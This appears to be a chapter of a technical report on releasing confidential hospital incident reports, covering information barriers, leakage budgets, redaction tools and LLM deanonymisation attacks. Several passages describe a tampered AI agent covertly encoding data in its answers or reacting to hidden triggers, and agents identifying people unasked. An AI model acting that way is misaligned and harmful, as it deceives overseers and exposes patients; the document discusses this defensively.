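Weapons inspectors faced this problem decades before language models existed. A good radiation measurement can confirm that a container holds a warhead, but it may also reveal how the warhead works. *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988) starts with an imaginary solution in which an impartial inspector examines everything, reports a single bit to colleagues, and then has all memory of the visit reliably erased.

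Sastre proposed a machine to take the inspector's place. It would display as little as possible, and only what both countries had agreed on. It would keep nothing in memory after losing power, and every measurement would take the same time so that the duration revealed nothing. The inspected country would control the machine before the measurement, because a leaked weapon design cannot be taken back. The inspecting country would take it home afterwards to look for tampering, because discovering a cheat a few days late does less harm than a leak.

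Brookhaven National Laboratory built a version called CIVET in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) says it had a custom circuit board and no operating system, and was meant to give inspectors a go/no-go result. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999) reports that CIVET verified warheads and their components in US exercises and demonstrations.

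A later device from Sandia National Laboratories, TRIS, checks whether an object matches a known type of warhead. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes how TRIS reduces the object's gamma-ray spectrum to 17 numbers and compares them with a stored template. The program scores the differences relative to the expected measurement error, and confirms a match only if the score (reduced chi-square) is below 4.

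TRIS handles classified data on a "red" processor, and a steel plate separates it from the "black" processor that runs the display. Once measurement begins, only whole-number codes pass between them, and each code selects a message that engineers wrote in advance. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version in which Sandia kept this split design.

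The four-verdict filter gives the hospital much of the confidentiality of a warhead inspection, but less assurance that the verdict is true. TRIS is a simple program, so both countries can read its code and check its arithmetic on 17 numbers. The hospital's filter relies on a language model's judgement of 10,000 reports, which nobody can check that way.

Russian experts who studied CIVET, one of the simple machines, with Vanier and colleagues still listed hidden memory and concealed transmitters among the possible weak points. They also considered software that gives a false result when it detects a hidden trigger, such as a radioactive label on the object. An attacker could plant a similar trigger in an incident report for a tampered model to detect. Hamel (2019) notes in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* that any system that captures the spectrum carries some risk of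 leaking it, even behind an information barrier.

### What a few bits can still give away

A low limit does not protect a small secret. "Did Mrs Hall receive a wrong dose?" has two possible answers, so one bit is enough to reveal the fact. Under Smith's formula, that bit can double the chance of guessing the answer, which turns an even chance into certainty. Most of the facts that the hospital's policy protects are similarly small. Differential privacy addresses this weakness more directly, because it limits the effect of any one patient's record instead of the size of the whole release.

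The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Smith compares asking whether a secret number equals a guess, as a login screen does, with asking whether it is larger than the guess. Either kind of question leaks 1 bit by Smith's measure when all values are equally likely. But 20 questions of the first kind can divide the possible values into only 21 groups, while 20 of the second kind, each chosen using the last answer, can divide them into more than a million.

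Any one of the hospital's 10,000 reports can be picked out with 14 questions that each halve the remaining reports, and the policy allows 20. The limit alone therefore does not protect a report, so the policy relies on the hospital's staff to reject questions that would narrow the search to a few people.

That safeguard works only if the agent answers the question it was asked. A tampered agent could ignore 20 approved questions about pumps and falls and use its answers to encode the number of one report, with 6 bits to spare. The researcher would see nothing odd, but an accomplice who knew the code could read the message. The agent would have to give some wrong answers, so hospital staff can test for this by checking a few answers against the reports.

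A failed release can also leak information. In Cankaya's design, a malicious computer could produce a wrong result on purpose so that the computers disagree and nothing is released, which leaks 1 bit to the other side. Timestamps can also hide data because nobody can verify their last digits, so Cankaya has both sides record arrival times themselves. Cankaya warns that where a machine handles very valuable secrets, leaking even fewer than ten bits can matter.

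### What the remedies cost

A query budget should cover everything a recipient asks, in every session and at every hospital in the group, and recipients who might pool their answers should share one budget. The budget also limits honest work. Seven of Rowstron's 21 audits used more than 40 questions. The model's answers to the more subjective questions were unstable, so a careful researcher would also want to ask some of them twice, which uses up more of the budget.

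**Agreed questions.** Rowstron suggests that the prover could approve each question before the auditor answers it. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* makes this approval part of the protocol. Both parties sign a plan, a model inside a TEE carries it out, and any change needs new signatures from both. *Auditor in a box* uses a similar arrangement. If the parties must settle every question in advance, the researcher can no longer follow up on a surprising answer. Rowstron's verifier chose its questions by following up on earlier answers.

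**Fixed timing.** Rowstron gives 20 minutes as an example of a constant response time. Forty questions asked one after another would then take more than 13 hours, whereas the slowest audit in the experiments, one of those with a wrong paper, took about 91 minutes. The hospital can avoid most of this delay because it approves all 20 questions together, so it can send the answers in one batch, in a fixed order, at noon on a set day.

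Removing the verdicts Unsure and Error would lower Rowstron's limit from 80 bits to 40, but the auditor would have to guess whenever the files were unclear. The hospital could also send "no" whenever the agent fails, so that a failure looks like any other answer. The researcher would then not know whether "no" meant that no pump had failed or that the software had crashed.

If the hospital reports faults, each question has three possible outcomes instead of two, and 20 questions can carry up to 31.7 bits instead of 20. That is nearly enough to single out one person among eight billion. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a tolerable rate of faults and investigate when the system exceeds it. If the hospital stops at the third fault, the limit falls to just under 27 bits. The researcher may then lose the remaining answers because of an accidental fault, at least until the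 hospital finds the cause.

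## Redacting documents with a language model

A redacted report keeps most of its original wording, so the hospital cannot limit what it releases to a few bits of information, as it can with a yes/no answer. The report is safe only if the hospital finds every passage that reveals a protected fact and the words it removes are actually gone from the file.

Take the report about the organ builder. The file is named webb_overdose.docx, its properties give Ana Ruiz as the author, and the text reads:

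> On 14 March 2025, Thomas Webb (record 4471902), who had fallen while repairing the chapel organ, received 50 mg of morphine instead of 5 mg on ward 7. Ana Ruiz had misread the chart. Dr Lowe (pager 4417) gave naloxone and Mr Webb recovered.

### From the original file to the redacted one

The hospital starts by extracting all the text in the file, including text that does not show on the page. Word-processor files can hold comments and deleted passages, scanned documents often carry an invisible text layer that the scanning software added, and most files have metadata such as the author's name. Here the file's name identifies the patient, and its properties identify the nurse who filed the report. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) reports that PDFs on security agencies' websites contained hidden information that an attacker could use to target their employees.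 Only three of the seven agencies that tried to clean their files did so properly.

Next, a tool or a person marks the continuous stretches of text to protect, called *spans*. The names and the record number are easy to find, but the mention of the chapel organ is not.

Each span then needs a treatment, and the right one depends on what the researcher needs to know:

| Original | Treatment | Result |
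|---|---|---|
| Thomas Webb, Mr Webb | Consistent placeholder | [PATIENT 1] |
| Ana Ruiz | Consistent placeholder | [NURSE 1] |
| Dr Lowe | Consistent placeholder | [DOCTOR 1] |
| Record and pager numbers | Removal | (nothing) |
| 14 March 2025 | Generalisation | 2025 |
| Ward 7 | Generalisation | an adult ward |
| Who had fallen while repairing the chapel organ | Rewriting | who had come in after a fall |
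| Drugs, doses, the misread chart | None | unchanged |

Using the same placeholder for a person throughout a report lets the researcher see that the patient who received the overdose is the one who recovered. The numbering should start again in each report. If [PATIENT 1] meant Mr Webb in all 50 reports, a reader who recognised him in one would know which patient he was in the others.

Some systems replace real names with realistic invented ones instead of placeholders. If such a system misses a real name, readers cannot easily tell it from the invented ones, whereas a missed name among placeholders stands out. But a researcher may mistake an invented detail for a fact.

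For some purposes, the kind of mask hardly matters. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained classifiers to predict from court documents whether a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, then tested them on redacted versions. One classifier scored 0.86 both on the original text and when labels such as [PERSON] replaced the names, 0.85 with random characters and 0.84 with rows of Xs. But predicting a verdict is a coarse task, and a researcher who wants to know who did what in an accident will lose more information when rows of Xs replace the names.

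A short program should make the replacements wherever possible, because a model that writes out the whole document again can damage it. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, the small model Gemma-7B altered medical records so heavily that they scored 0.07 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Records that clinicians had redacted by hand scored 0.93. The model can instead return a list of spans with their positions, and the program then changes only those characters. It needs the positions because deleting every "May" to protect a nurse of that name would also delete the month.

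Using a program also gives a tampered model far fewer ways to hide information in the output than letting it rewrite the text freely. The model can still hide some, because its choice to mask or keep a harmless word can encode one bit.

Finally the hospital builds a new file from the changed text, with a neutral name and empty properties, instead of editing the old one. It then extracts the text of the new file with a different tool and searches for every string it removed. The report now reads:

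> On an adult ward in 2025, [PATIENT 1], who had come in after a fall, received 50 mg of morphine instead of 5 mg. [NURSE 1] had misread the chart. [DOCTOR 1] gave naloxone and [PATIENT 1] recovered.

### How removed text survives in a PDF

A PDF page is a list of instructions for which characters to draw and where. Drawing a black rectangle over a name adds another instruction but leaves the name in the file, where any reader can copy it.

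*Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) tested 11 popular redaction tools and found two that worked this way. It also searched an archive of about ten million US court documents and found 710 that contained blacked-out names anyone could copy, 6,541 names in total.

The other tools removed the text, but most left a gap of exactly the same width. In most fonts a "w" is wider than an "i", so the width of the gap rules out many candidates for the missing text. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" would all fit the same gap, but "cat" would be too narrow.

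Microsoft Word makes the problem worse when it saves a PDF, because it shifts characters by less than a pixel to correct small rounding errors in the layout. These errors build up from left to right along the line, so the positions of the characters after a name depend on the name. Many redaction tools preserve those positions. An attacker can lay out the same line with each name from a list and keep the names that reproduce the shifts exactly. Bland and colleagues' software tests about 80,000 guesses a second on an old laptop.

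They simulated this attack on American surnames in 10-point type. For a PDF from Word 2007–2016 in Calibri, the best guess was right 81% of the time. In Courier, where every character has the same width, the gap reveals only the number of letters, which provides 2.7 of the 13.1 bits needed to determine the surname.

The results on real documents were less alarming. Bland and colleagues found 769 vulnerable names in two collections of US government documents. Using a list of seven million possible names, they narrowed only three of these to a single candidate. In the collection that held most of the vulnerable names, the median redaction matched 494 candidates. The danger is much greater when the attacker has a short list. If 20 nurses work on ward 7, identifying one takes 4.3 bits of information, and the width of a surname in Times New Roman reveals about 7.8 bits on average.

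Converting the page to an image does not fully solve this, because the gap is still visible. Bland and colleagues estimate that an image at 300 dots per inch leaves about 8 of the 11 bits of information that a name's exact width reveals. The most secure method, which the US National Security Agency recommends, is to replace the sensitive text in the original document before creating the PDF. A court cannot always do this, because it may have to preserve the document's layout. The hospital has no such duty, so it can use a placeholder like [NURSE 1], which has the same width whatever name it replaces.

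### Four ways to find the spans

*Pattern matching* uses written rules, such as "seven digits after the word 'record'". It needs almost no computing power and gives the same result every time, and a reviewer can read the rules. It misses anything without a fixed format, including most names.

*Named-entity recognition* uses a model trained to label words as people, places or organisations. It finds names that no rule describes, but it doesn't distinguish confidential names from others. Small *dedicated models* are trained to label personal data specifically. *Prompted frontier models* are large general-purpose models that can follow instructions written in ordinary language, so the hospital can give them its own policy to apply to the document.

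*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared all four on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. Annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. *Recall* is the share of those identifiers that a tool removed, and *precision* is the share of its removals that matched a marked identifier.

| Tool | Type | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
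| Patterns alone | Rules | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| spaCy with patterns | General entity recognition | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| Stanford TiDE | Clinical entity recognition with rules | 75.9% | about 80% |
| OpenMed PII | Small dedicated model | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompted frontier model | 93.1% | about 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted frontier model | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prompted frontier model | 98.3% | about 70% |

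The comparison is unfair to TiDE, which normally also searches for each patient's real identifiers from a list. Palacios and colleagues switched this off because the other tools had no such list. The hospital knows the names of its patients and staff, so it should search for them directly, whatever else it uses.

The frontier models did best where the format was irregular. TiDE found 47.9% of phone numbers, and the four best language models averaged about 49 percentage points more, because they could recognise a pager code or an internal extension from the words around it. They were weak on identifiers that take local knowledge to recognise. Knowing the US list of identifiers, for example, isn't enough to recognise that "TCH" gives away Texas Children's Hospital. Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet 4.6 missed in one run, 61 were local. When Palacios and colleagues named the local categories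 in the prompt, the model caught 48 of those 61.

The test also exposed mistakes in the human labels. The language models removed 414 identifiers that the annotators had not marked, which lowered the models' precision scores. An expert checked 49 of these, from the notes with the largest discrepancies, and judged every one to be a real identifier.

Palacios and colleagues tried 14 ways of combining several model calls, such as having one model redact and another audit the result. None scored higher than a single well-written prompt on a combined measure of recall and precision.

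Frontier models cost more to run, and unless the hospital can run one itself, it must send them the unredacted reports. Palacios and colleagues used Amazon's cloud service under a contract that forbids keeping the text or training on it. The hospital could sign a similar contract, but it would then rely on the provider as well as its own systems. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, avoids this by combining patterns, a clinical entity recogniser and a mid-sized language model on local hardware. In its most cautious setting, the combination found 95.3% of identifiers in a set of discharge summaries, 21.5 percentage points more than an existing open tool, although almost all of the gain came from computer-generated names. If any detector fails, Burkin's software stops instead of passing the document on with fewer checks. The hospital should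 copy this feature, because otherwise a crashed detector looks like one that found nothing.

### A small model in detail: Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model for finding personal data, in April 2026. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 50 million at a time, and it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. The model labels text rather than generating it. It reads the document in one pass and assigns each token a probability for each label. It then picks the most plausible sequence of labels, so that a name is marked as one span instead of several fragments. The labels cover eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

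This design suits a system that treats its model as untrusted. Privacy Filter does not take instructions, so the sentence "leave all names in place" in an incident report is not treated as a command. But this also means the hospital has to train the model further to give it a new policy.

In its model card, OpenAI (2026) reports 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision on a large set of synthetic texts. Recall depended heavily on context in other tests. It was 86.3% when a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" came before the item, 70.5% when the phrase came afterwards, and 58.4% with no phrase. Unusual formats also lowered recall, to 67.4% for items with the digits written out as words and 63.1% for those with unusual spacing. The model also performed poorly when a text introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number only much later.

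Tests by others confirm that the 98% does not hold for every kind of document. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 sets of texts. On synthetic medical consultations it had 81.8% recall and 32.4% precision, while GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, reached 94.9% recall. The precision is low partly because the test counts only the details of the person asking the question as personal data, so masking a relative's name counts as an error.

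*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that, on real hospital notes in Dutch, OpenAI's detector found 82.5% of dates and 84.7% of caregivers' names, but only 12.6% of healthcare organisations and no professions, neither of which is among its eight categories. A local model trained on such notes found 99.9% of the dates and 99.4% of the caregivers' names, about as many as two human annotators did.

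So a small model can match people at finding common identifiers if it is trained on the right documents, though the number it needs varies. OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's combined score on the medical and legal texts from 0.55 to 0.96 by training it on a tenth of the available examples. Uppala found that about 500 labelled examples were enough for an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, to overtake Privacy Filter without extra training on general synthetic text, but about 1,000 medical examples put it barely ahead. It would be reasonable for the hospital to label several hundred incident reports if it expects to redact thousands.

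OpenAI describes the model as an aid and not a guarantee of anonymity, and it recommends human review for medical documents.

### How many reports still contain a miss

A tool with 99% recall can still leave identifiers in many reports, because recall is measured per identifier, and one miss can be enough to expose a patient. Suppose every report contains ten identifiers and the tool's errors are independent. The chance that it catches all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. The other 9.6% of reports, about 956 of the hospital's 10,000, would contain at least one miss.

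| Recall per identifier | Reports with a miss, out of 10,000 | Out of the 50 for release |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (Sonnet 4.6 on the Texas notes) | 3,352 | 17 |
| 98.6% | 1,315 | 7 |
| 99% | 956 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.5 |

The second row shows human performance. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compared clinicians' redactions with each other and found 98.6% recall. Every disagreement arose because one clinician had overlooked a word, and nobody disputed that the word was an identifier once it was pointed out.

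Longer documents are more likely to have an identifier left in them. The Texas notes with identifiers had about 55 each, and at that length a tool with 99% recall would miss at least one in 42% of the notes. Some researchers therefore measure recall by whole notes rather than single identifiers. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports that the small model Mistral 7B had a recall of 93.3% by this stricter measure on emergency records, and 99.2% for names alone. Four of the 3,000 notes in the test still contained a name, and in one case it was the patient's.

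Real errors are correlated. A model that does not recognise the local name of a building will miss it wherever it occurs. At 99% recall, the 10,000 reports contain 1,000 missed identifiers on average, which could be spread over 1,000 reports or concentrated in as few as 100. Clustered errors expose fewer people and are easier to correct, because a reviewer who spots the building's name once can search for it everywhere.

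Missing some identifiers does more harm than missing others. In the Texas notes, 72.1% of the identifiers were dates, so a tool could score well overall while missing many of the rarer identifiers. The hospital should set a separate target for each category, with the highest targets for names and record numbers.

### Removing too much

The hospital could reach 100% recall by blacking out every page, but removing harmless text, known as *over-redaction*, can ruin a report for research. The general entity recogniser in the Texas test made 7,832 unnecessary removals in 100 notes because it labelled drugs, diagnoses and body parts as names. In Mr Webb's report, the same mistake could remove "morphine" and "naloxone", so the researcher would not know which drug he overdosed on or which drug was used to treat him.

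The sample output in OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter probably masks too much. It masks a product's launch date as a private date, although the model card limits that category to dates that identify a private person.

Clear instructions reduce over-redaction. Palacios and colleagues added pairs of examples to the prompt to show which clinical terms to leave alone. Precision rose for all seven models that produced valid output, by 5.4 points on average. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from 19.8% precision with the basic prompt to 92.4% with the full one. Sonnet 4.6, which rarely removed too much, had its best combined score with the basic prompt, so the hospital needs to test prompts on the model it will use.

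### Removing facts instead of words

All of these scores count words that a tool should have removed. But the hospital's policy protects facts, and a reader may still be able to infer a fact after the obvious words are removed. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) is a test built around this difference.

The study used 514 texts: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and 36 student essays. A language model broke each text into propositions, including ones the text only implies. For example, if a writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, one proposition may be that the writer works there. The model then drafted security policies and marked which propositions violated them, and two experts corrected the results. This produced 8,053 propositions and 187 policies, some as narrow as "instructor names" and others as broad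 as "strategic business plan".

A redaction system receives a text and its policies. Afterwards a grading model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which propositions a reader could still infer from the redacted text. The two scores are

security = sensitive propositions removed / all sensitive propositions

utility = harmless propositions kept / all harmless propositions

Jeon and colleagues compared masking with a method they call adversarial redaction. In that method the model first lists everything in the text that violates the policy, with reasons, and then rewrites those passages in general terms, so that "John Doe" becomes "the employee". The model can repeat the process on its own output. They tested 11 models, and these six are representative (security first, then utility, rounded to whole per cent):

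| Model | Masking | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 / 80 | 72 / 49 | 77 / 46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42 / 76 | 63 / 57 | 81 / 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 / 82 | 68 / 55 | 77 / 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45 / 78 | 60 / 69 | 69 / 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44 / 76 | 56 / 69 | 62 / 60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52 / 73 | 64 / 59 | 76 / 44 |

Masking left more than half of the sensitive facts in place with nearly every model, and using a stronger model did not help. Rewriting removed far more of them, but it also removed harmless facts. Getting the best security score, 80.9%, meant losing almost two thirds of the harmless content.

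In one of the Enron emails, a manager recommends Patti Sullivan for an award because she worked seven days a week for two months while a colleague was on leave. GPT-4.1-mini's masked version hides the names but keeps the seven-day weeks and the colleague's absence, so anyone from the office would recognize her. The first rewrite replaces her working hours with "exceptional dedication" but leaves "Bob" in the greeting and "Phillip" in the signature. The second rewrite removes those names too, leaving little information beyond the fact that somebody worked hard.

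Jeon and colleagues also redacted the texts themselves to see what was possible. Their three versions scored 62.8 / 85.2, 69.8 / 66.0 and 72.6 / 57.5, and kept roughly 10 to 25 points more of the harmless content than the models did at similar levels of security. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed this gap.

The absolute numbers are not very reliable, however, because they depend heavily on the grader. When GPT-5 graded the texts that GPT-4.1 had masked, the security score was 86.6% instead of 36.4%. Jeon and colleagues consider the stronger graders too strict about what counts as inferable, and note that the ranking of the three methods stayed the same. Their own grader made few mistakes on complete texts and on texts without the relevant evidence, but half-redacted texts are harder to grade. The grader also sees the proposition it is looking for, so it may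 accept "[Redacted] worked seven days a week" as evidence about Patti Sullivan. A stranger could not make that connection, but a colleague who already suspected the text was about her could. The hospital should therefore use such scores to choose between methods, and judge whether a particular report is safe by having testers try to identify the people in it.

In one of the smaller experiments, GPT-4.1-nano's security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2% when it received each text in pieces, because a later passage can make an earlier one revealing. The hospital's model should therefore be given the whole report at once. In another, 3.4% of the statements in GPT-4.1's rewritten texts had no support in the originals. An invented detail in a safety report could mislead the research.

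### Where people disagree about what to remove

*RedactionBench*, by Brynjólfsson and colleagues, has a confusingly similar name but tests whether a tool masks the right characters. Its 200 documents range from discharge summaries and tax forms to server logs. The labels sort text into mandatory items, which must always be removed; contextual items, which some readers would remove and others would keep; and harmless text.

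Its measure, the *R-Score*, is

R = mandatory items covered / (all mandatory items + penalty for partly covered contextual items + penalty for masking harmless text)

A tool gets partial credit for masking part of a mandatory item. It loses no points for masking a whole contextual item or leaving it alone, but it does for masking half of one. Each stretch of harmless text that it masks adds 1 to the denominator, or 2 if the stretch fills the entire gap between two items.

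The score treats missed items and needless masking alike, which is awkward for a hospital. Suppose a document has 12 items that must be masked. A tool that leaves three of them exposed and makes no other mistake scores 9/12 = 0.75. A tool that masks all 12, along with four harmless words, exposes no secrets but gets the same score, 12/16 = 0.75.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 models. Frontier models with file-editing tools had the highest average, 0.71. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, which is strong for its size, and the best small generative model scored 0.45. The frontier models did better when the task looked like editing a file than when they simply received a request to redact, which also supports having software apply the changes.

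For comparison, 85 people with university degrees redacted parts of the documents. On the 48 documents that allow a direct comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, and Privacy Filter scored 0.64. The people scored 0.77, based on their most common decision for each character. They were not experts, and they scored lowest on medical documents, at 0.64.

The participants removed 89.4% of the mandatory items and 47.7% of the contextual items, and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone. They followed quite different rules for the contextual items. Some removed nearly all of them and others hardly any, so a figure close to half need not mean that everyone was guessing. The labels allow either choice for these items, so a model can't be right or wrong about them until somebody decides which ones to remove.

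The hospital can make many of these decisions in advance and give the model and the human reviewers the same list of rules. The rules might replace ward names with ward types, keep job titles and reduce exact dates to years. The Texas results suggest that current models will follow such a list fairly well. But nobody writing the list would have thought of the chapel organ, and the surest way to find a detail like that is to have someone try to identify the patient from the redacted report.

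## Testing redacted text by trying to identify people

A redaction tool can remove every identifier on its list and still leave a person easy to recognise, as with the report about the organ builder. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) give the example of an online comment whose writer was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is 25 now. Either statement is enough to work out the writer's age. A tool that masks only one of them scores 50% on recall but does not protect the age at all.

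### How a pool of candidates shrinks

Suppose the hospital releases this report:

> In March 2025, [STUDENT 1], a student midwife, fainted during an emergency caesarean and broke her wrist. She had stopped taking her epilepsy medication.

The name, exact date and ward are gone. A curious reader can still start with everyone who works or trains at the hospital group and rule people out (the numbers are invented):

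| Detail the reader uses | Candidates left | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 0.008% |
| Role: student midwife | 80 | 1.25% |
| Date: on placement in March 2025 | 25 | 4% |
| Rare event: came back with a wrist in plaster | 1 | 100% |

The role alone supplies more than half of the 13.6 bits needed to identify one person out of 12,000, although few people would call a job title an identifier. Changing "March 2025" to "2025" would make some students possible matches again, but only one of them broke a wrist, so that detail would still identify the person.

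The hospital can also use the table to decide what to change. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymisation tools, measures risk by the probability of a correct match and cites guidance that 5% or lower is acceptable for personal data. By that standard, the hospital could keep the role and the month, which leave a 4% chance of a correct match, but would have to describe the injury less specifically.

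A hospital can rarely list what outsiders know about its patients, so the pool is harder to calculate. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, estimated the risk from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital. After a standard tool had removed the identifiers, they trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and local income level, and the year and month of the note. They then picked a patient at random from those in a database who matched the predictions. At the best setting, this identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, or 1 in 294. Using the most common value of each fact instead of the model's predictions identified the right patient at most 0.0091% of the time, or about 1 in 11,000.

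This attacker had a complete list of patients, which few outsiders have, but knew nothing about any particular patient. The diagnosis alone let the model predict the borough somewhat better than chance. The hospital can't remove the diagnosis without removing what the researcher wants to study.

### How to run the test

An attack-based test measures redaction by whether someone can name the person in the text, rather than by how many words were removed. Testers try to identify the person as a motivated intruder would.

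1. **Choose the targets.** The hospital can test all 50 reports it plans to release. It knows who is in them, so it can mark the attacker's answers.
2. **Fix the attacker's background knowledge and budget.** The hospital has already set these in its release policy.
3. **Let a model with a search tool propose candidates.** For each report it returns a name and a confidence rating, or no name.
4. **Run the same attacker without the report.** This baseline matters most for facts that are easy to guess. An attacker who is right half the time about a yes/no fact may have learned nothing from the release.
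5. **Report three figures.** *Success* is the share of all targets that the attacker names correctly. *Precision* is the share of its named candidates that are correct. *Abstentions* are the targets for which it names nobody.

A single success rate would hide important differences. Suppose one attacker names somebody for all 50 reports and is right about five, while another names only five people and is right every time. Both succeed on 10% of the reports, but the second attacker's answers are reliable enough to act on. The first attacker causes a different harm by linking 45 people to accidents they had nothing to do with.

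Precision also depends on the choice of targets. Let π be the share of targets who have a match among the attacker's candidates. Let r be the share of these whom the attacker names correctly, and w the share for whom it names the wrong person. Let f be the share of the other targets for whom it names anyone at all. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give the formula

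precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an attacker names the right person for 40% of targets who have a match, names the wrong person for 4% of them, and names someone for 4% of targets who have no match. If every target has a match, precision (the share of names that are correct) is 91%. If only one target in 20 has a match, precision drops to 33%, because most of the names are for targets who have none. A test that uses only targets with a match will make the attacker's claims look too reliable.

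The test can itself leak confidential information, because an agent that searches the web for "student midwife broken wrist caesarean" sends details of an unapproved report to a search company. The hospital can avoid this by copying news stories, staff directories and other public pages into the secure environment and letting a local model search those, although the model will then miss anything the hospital did not copy.

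### What attackers have managed to identify

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, used a fixed collection of this kind to try to restore masked passages in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which annotators had redacted by hand. For each passage, the software looked up related documents and a small language model filled in the gap. With court summaries, legal reports and computer-written articles about the cases, it restored at most 12.1% of the passages exactly. With the original judgments in the collection, it restored up to 44.7%.

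Charpentier and Lison then strengthened the attacker by using a version of the model trained to reason step by step, running it several times with the gaps in a different order, and combining the answers in a weighted vote. The figures rose to 15.3% and 57.2%, so background knowledge made much more difference than the better method. Many of the redacted passages were dates, places or organisations, so restoring one did not necessarily identify a person.

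The second figure shows that a failed attack does not mean the redacted text is safe. This attacker had every unredacted judgment in its collection and still missed 43% of the passages, even though a person with the same documents could have copied them out. It missed them because it was a weak attacker, not because the redaction protected them.

Experiments with live web search have identified real people. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists because they seemed to mention published work. An agent searched for each publication and gave its highest confidence rating in seven cases. Li checked these by hand and accepted six of the matches. Some of the matched publications were dissertations,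 which have a single author, but a match to a joint paper only narrowed the interviewee down to its authors. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues tried another agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 identifications to be correct, but could not confirm them because the published interviews do not include the participants' names.

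Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so that its answers could be checked. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked the agent to find the person. It named 226 users correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and abstained on 86. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each profile cost $1 to $4. People who link to their real names are probably less careful about what they post, so the success rate would be lower for people who try to stay anonymous.

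A larger pool of accounts gave only limited protection. In another experiment, the attacker matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts at 90% precision. It found 68.3% of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. The amount of text mattered more. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles, the attacker matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The policy's rule that testers examine releases together therefore matters most for patients who appear in several reports.

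In the largest replication, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews. They found 43 matches for which the agent gave the same name in at least three of four runs. They then built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, so they knew the correct name for each. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of these interviews.

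The models' confidence ratings also helped show which of their answers were right. For the six strongest models, precision was 18% to 45% across all the names they gave, but 89% to 97% across those they rated as high confidence. An attacker with thousands of documents could use these ratings to decide which matches to pursue. Web search helped, but three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% of the people without it, using what they had learned in training.

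These people had all sought some publicity, and Wen and Li caution against applying the rates to the general population. Even within this group, the attackers on average correctly named about half of the professors with high confidence, but only 6% of the actors. A professor's specialism and publications are distinctive and easy to search. Most hospital patients have left much less about themselves online, so the greater danger for them may be a colleague or neighbour who already knows part of their story.

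An honest researcher's AI could also identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary analysis tasks involving anonymised records and a second source with overlapping details. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The hospital's policy forbids recipients from using the reports to assess a person, but it should also forbid them from letting an agent combine the reports with other data about named people.

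### Rewriting until the attack fails

An attacker that explains its reasoning also shows the hospital which details to change. In *adversarial rewriting*, which Staab and colleagues introduced, one model reads the text and tries to infer the protected facts. A second model uses those inferences to rewrite the passages that led to them in more general terms. The first model then attacks the new version. The two steps repeat until the attack fails or the process reaches a fixed number of rounds.

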